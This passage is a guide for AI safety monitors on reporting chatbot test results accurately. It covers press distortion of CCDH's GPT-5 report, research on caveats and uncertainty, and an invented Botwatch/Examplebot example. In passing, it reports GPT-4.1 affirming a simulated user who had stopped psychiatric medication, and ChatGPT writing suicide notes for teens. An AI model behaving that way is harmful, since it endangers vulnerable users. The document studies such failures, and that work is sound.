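Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, compared the two kinds of figure in a real BBC News story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One group read that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, and another that it lowered the risk from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. In a survey of 1,093 readers afterwards, those who had seen only the 50% had to guess the two absolute risks, and their median errors were 11 and 6 percentage points. Those who had seen the absolute risks typically remembered them exactly, and readers found the absolute version just as interesting.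 Remembering a number is easier than guessing it, but readers of a notice that gives only a relative change have to guess.

Monitors also go too far when they infer motives from outputs. After the GPT-5 report, CCDH's head, Imran Ahmed, said that without oversight AI companies would "trade safety for engagement no matter the cost". GPT-5's frequent offers to continue a conversation are consistent with that motive, but also with a clumsy attempt to be helpful.

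A shocking transcript can be misleading even when it is genuine. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* describes GPT-4.1 congratulating a simulated user who had stopped taking psychiatric medication and claimed to make streetlights go out. This shows that the failure is possible and serious, but not how often it happens or whether it used to be rarer. A monitor that publishes a transcript should include the failure rate and explain how it chose the example, such as "one of 65 failures, picked at random".

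Words for mental states also cause problems. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a guide for language-AI researchers who talk to journalists, treats terms like "understand" as a separate challenge because their meaning is ambiguous. Readers can check the statement "the chatbot didn't mention a crisis line" but not "the chatbot didn't care."

### How the press covered the GPT-5 report

The coverage of CCDH's October 2025 report shows how quickly qualifications disappear. Booth (2025) was fairly careful in *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*, written for The Guardian. The article's first sentence says the newer version gave more harmful answers "to some prompts" and attributes the claim to campaigners, but the print headline left out both qualifications. Landymore then retold the story for the website Futurism in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research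 Finds*, relying partly on The Guardian's coverage.

| Source | Wording | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Booth, first sentence | "more harmful answers to some prompts" | Little, though it doesn't mention that the difference could be chance |
| Booth, print headline | "giving more harmful responses, tests show" | "Some prompts" has gone, and "claimed" has become "show" |
| MLex | "significantly more harmful responses when integrated into ChatGPT" | The totals weren't statistically significant, and CCDH made the comparison through the API |
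| Quinn, headline | "GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats" | The 99% was the share of answers that encouraged the user to continue, whether or not the answer was harmful |
| Landymore, first sentence | "It’s official" | One campaign group's test has become a settled fact |

Landymore's article gives the counts and OpenAI's objections, but only after the headline and several paragraphs. It also calls GPT-5 "demonstrably a step backwards" on safety, which the counts don't demonstrate.

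CCDH shared responsibility with the journalists. Ahmed's quotation about an "upgrade" that generates more potential harm was already unqualified when they received it. Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2018), in *Communicating health risks in science publications*, argue that researchers are often the source of the problem in health research too. CCDH could have offered a headline such as "GPT-5 gave more harmful answers than GPT-4o in one API test", which is short enough to print and hard to misread.

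### Do caveats reduce coverage?

Including caveats in a notice may not reduce its news coverage. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) compared 996 press releases with 1,250 news stories. When a release about journal research exaggerated a causal claim, 80% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 26% when it didn't. The study found no clear evidence that exaggeration increased coverage or that caveats reduced it. Stories were far more likely to include a caveat if the release had one.

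A randomised trial gives stronger evidence about coverage. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) took 312 press releases from nine British press offices and suggested extra caveats for about half of them, chosen at random. About 53% of the releases with suggested caveats got into the news, compared with 56% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

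The trial also found that only 20% of the stories included a caveat, even when the final press release had one. Headlines are worse. In one sample from the medical news site of *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, the official journal for German physicians, 78 headlines stated flatly that one thing caused another, but only 32 of the press releases behind them had done so, according to *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*.

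A monitor should state the limits of its test in the claim itself. If a notice says "Examplebot has become unsafe" and adds later that the test covered only the API, most journalists will leave out the second part. The limit is harder to leave out if the notice says "Examplebot's API has become unsafe."

### Does stating uncertainty cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiments on this question. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a statistic, such as that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. One group saw only the number. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number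 was 4.52 with no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance.

The researchers ran three more online experiments and pooled the results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. It used the share of older COVID-19 patients who needed hospital care (17%, with a range of 10% to 34%). The table shows how much each kind of uncertainty changed trust. The first column is in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect, and the second is in points on a seven-point scale.

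| | van der Bles and colleagues, pooled | Kerr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Range: trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Range: trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Vague statement: trust in the number | −0.55 | −0.26 |
| Vague statement: trust in the source | −0.21 | −0.12 |

Giving a range with a number lowers readers' trust only slightly. Nearly all of the drop is in trust in the number itself, and people should trust a number a bit less if it is uncertain. In a further test on the live BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with or without the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range had no detectable effect on trust in the number or in the statisticians.

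The word "estimated" did no harm, but readers didn't seem to notice it, so it is no substitute for a range. Doubling the width of the range made little difference, so a small monitor has little reason to hide a wide one.

Kerr and colleagues never found that reporting uncertainty raised trust. The statistics in these experiments came from official or scientific sources and didn't accuse a company of anything. A provider might quote a monitor's interval as an admission that the finding is worthless, and none of the experiments tested how readers would respond to that.

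### A worked example

This example is invented. A monitor called Botwatch sends 500 prompts about self-harm to Examplebot, a chatbot made by Example AI, through the API. The March version handles 470 correctly (94%), and the June version handles 435 (87%). Treating the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% interval for the fall is:

0.07 ± 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 500 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 500) ≈ 0.07 ± 0.036

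The fall is between 3 and 11 percentage points. Both versions are still available, so a second team tests each one on the same 500 prompts, using prompts and a grader of its own. Correct answers drop from 466 to 436, or 6 percentage points.

An overstated notice might read:

> **It's proved: Examplebot is now twice as dangerous**
>
> Example AI has quietly made Examplebot far worse, putting profit before vulnerable people's lives. In shocking new tests, dangerous answers more than doubled. One suicidal teenager begged for help, and Examplebot coldly changed the subject. Millions of people are now at risk. Independent experts have confirmed the findings, and Example AI refuses to explain itself. Delete the app today.

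A sound one might read:

> **Examplebot's API handles self-harm prompts worse than in March**
>
> Botwatch sent the same 500 English prompts to examplebot-0301 on 3 March and examplebot-0601 on 9 June, through the API. Correct answers fell from 470 (94%) to 435 (87%), a drop of 7 points (between 3 and 11). A second team found a 6-point drop using new prompts. Botwatch grades this result "regression replicated, cause unknown". Neither team tested the app. Example AI says it is investigating. A charity funds Botwatch; no AI company does. Anyone in a crisis can call [crisis-line number] instead of using a chatbot. Full results are at [link]. The next test is on 2 July.

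| Overstated wording | Why the evidence doesn't support it | What the sound notice does |
|---|---|---|
| "It's proved" | One replication is good evidence but not proof | Gives the grade |
| "Twice as dangerous", "more than doubled" | Failures did rise from 30 to 65, but 87% of answers were still correct, and a failure may be a missing phone number | Gives both counts, both rates and an interval |
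| "Examplebot", "far worse" | Both teams tested one behaviour on one surface | Names the behaviour, API, language, versions and dates |
| "Quietly" | Test scores don't show whether the company announced a change | Says the cause is unknown |
| "Putting profit before vulnerable people's lives" | Outputs don't reveal motives | Says nothing about motives |
| "One suicidal teenager begged for help" | The teenager was a test prompt, and one answer isn't a rate | Reports all 500 prompts |
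| "Coldly" | This describes a feeling, not an output | Counts correct answers |
| "Millions of people are now at risk" | Nobody knows how many people the API's answers reach | Makes no estimate |
| "Independent experts have confirmed the findings" | One team confirmed a fall in the score and nothing else | Says what the second team did and found |
| "Refuses to explain itself" | The company says it is investigating | Reports the reply |
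| "Delete the app today" | Neither team tested the app, and another chatbot could be worse | Says so, and gives a crisis line |

The overstated notice also leaves out Botwatch's funding, the next test and any way to check the results. If there is room for only one figure, as in a social media post, Botwatch should use the second team's 6 points.

### Withholding harmful detail

A monitor can describe a dangerous answer without repeating it. AP's *New study sheds light on ChatGPT's alarming interactions with teens* reported that ChatGPT had written suicide notes and poems about self-harm, and stated that AP wasn't repeating their wording or the harmful details. Readers could understand how serious the problem was without learning anything they could use to hurt themselves.

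In a notice about self-harm answers, a monitor should withhold methods, quantities and the phrasings that reliably produce them. It can publish the rates, the topics and what a good answer would have included. If a safeguard no longer works, the monitor should also withhold the way to bypass it and any answer that would help someone carry out an attack. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, recommends content warnings for sensitive material, but a warning won't stop someone who is looking for instructions.

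Withholding the prompts means that readers can't check the result for themselves. A trusted second team can do it for them:

1. The monitor picks a team that has no stake in the outcome and can store dangerous material securely.
2. The two sign an agreement that forbids the team to share the prompts and answers but leaves it free to publish its conclusions, including that the monitor was wrong.
3. The monitor sends the sealed files in encrypted form. The team computes their hashes and compares them with the ones the monitor lodged before contacting the provider.
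4. The team grades the answers again without seeing the monitor's verdicts.
5. It sends its own prompts to the model, if the model is still available.
6. It publishes a signed statement of what it received, what it checked and where it disagreed.

The team may not need to read every answer. In the Examplebot case, it could read all 95 answers that Botwatch marked as failures, mixed with a random 100 of the 470 that passed in March. If none of those 100 is a failure, then very probably less than 3% of the 470, or about 14 answers, are missed failures, which is too few to explain a fall of 35.

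Some material shouldn't go even to a second team. In many countries, possessing sexual images of children is a crime whatever the reason. Only one of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance about such material. A monitor that might come across this material should get legal advice before testing and should never attach it to a report.

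### After publication

The notice should give the date of the next test, and the monitor should publish the result whatever it is. Suppose Examplebot gets 455 of 500 right on 2 July (91%). That is 4 points above June (95% interval about 0 to 8) and 3 points below March (95% interval about 0 to 6). The model may have recovered almost completely or hardly at all. Botwatch should say this and run more prompts before it announces a fix.

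If the fault has gone, the monitor should report the repair as prominently as it reported the fault. A monitor that sent the first notice to two hundred journalists should send them the second one too, though many won't cover it. It should also change the headline on the original page so that people who search for the product can see that the warning is out of date.

A monitor should list its corrections in a dated changelog at the front of its report, even when they don't affect its conclusion. After OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it quietly changed several of the benchmark scores in the announcement, as Fortune (2026) reported. Some of the new scores were better for Astra, and some were worse for Anthropic's models. The changes may all have been right, but quiet changes in a company's own favour invite suspicion. Anthropic (2026) was open about a much smaller error, recording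 in a changelog of this kind that it had corrected one score in its report on Claude Opus 4.6 from 70.7% to 70.6%. *Evaluation Cards* says reports should also state where readers can find the current authoritative version, which helps when old copies are circulating.

If the claim itself was wrong, the monitor should withdraw the notice rather than just correct it. Scientific journals announce a retraction in a separate note. The 2024 *Retraction Note* for a paper by Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, for example, has its own date and permanent identifier. A monitor can likewise give the withdrawal its own page and link to it at the top of the original notice. Deleting the notice would leave anyone who had already quoted it with no way to learn that it was wrong.

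The withdrawal should state the error in its first sentence, for example, "Examplebot's score did not fall; our grader changed between March and June." It should then explain how the monitor found the mistake, how long the original notice was up and which other findings used the same grader. The monitor should send the withdrawal directly to the provider, any regulator it had told and every journalist who covered the story.

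Each withdrawn notice goes on the monitor's public list of past signals, with the cause of the false alarm. If four of a monitor's five false alarms came from changes in its grader, the monitor and its readers know to check the grader first next time.
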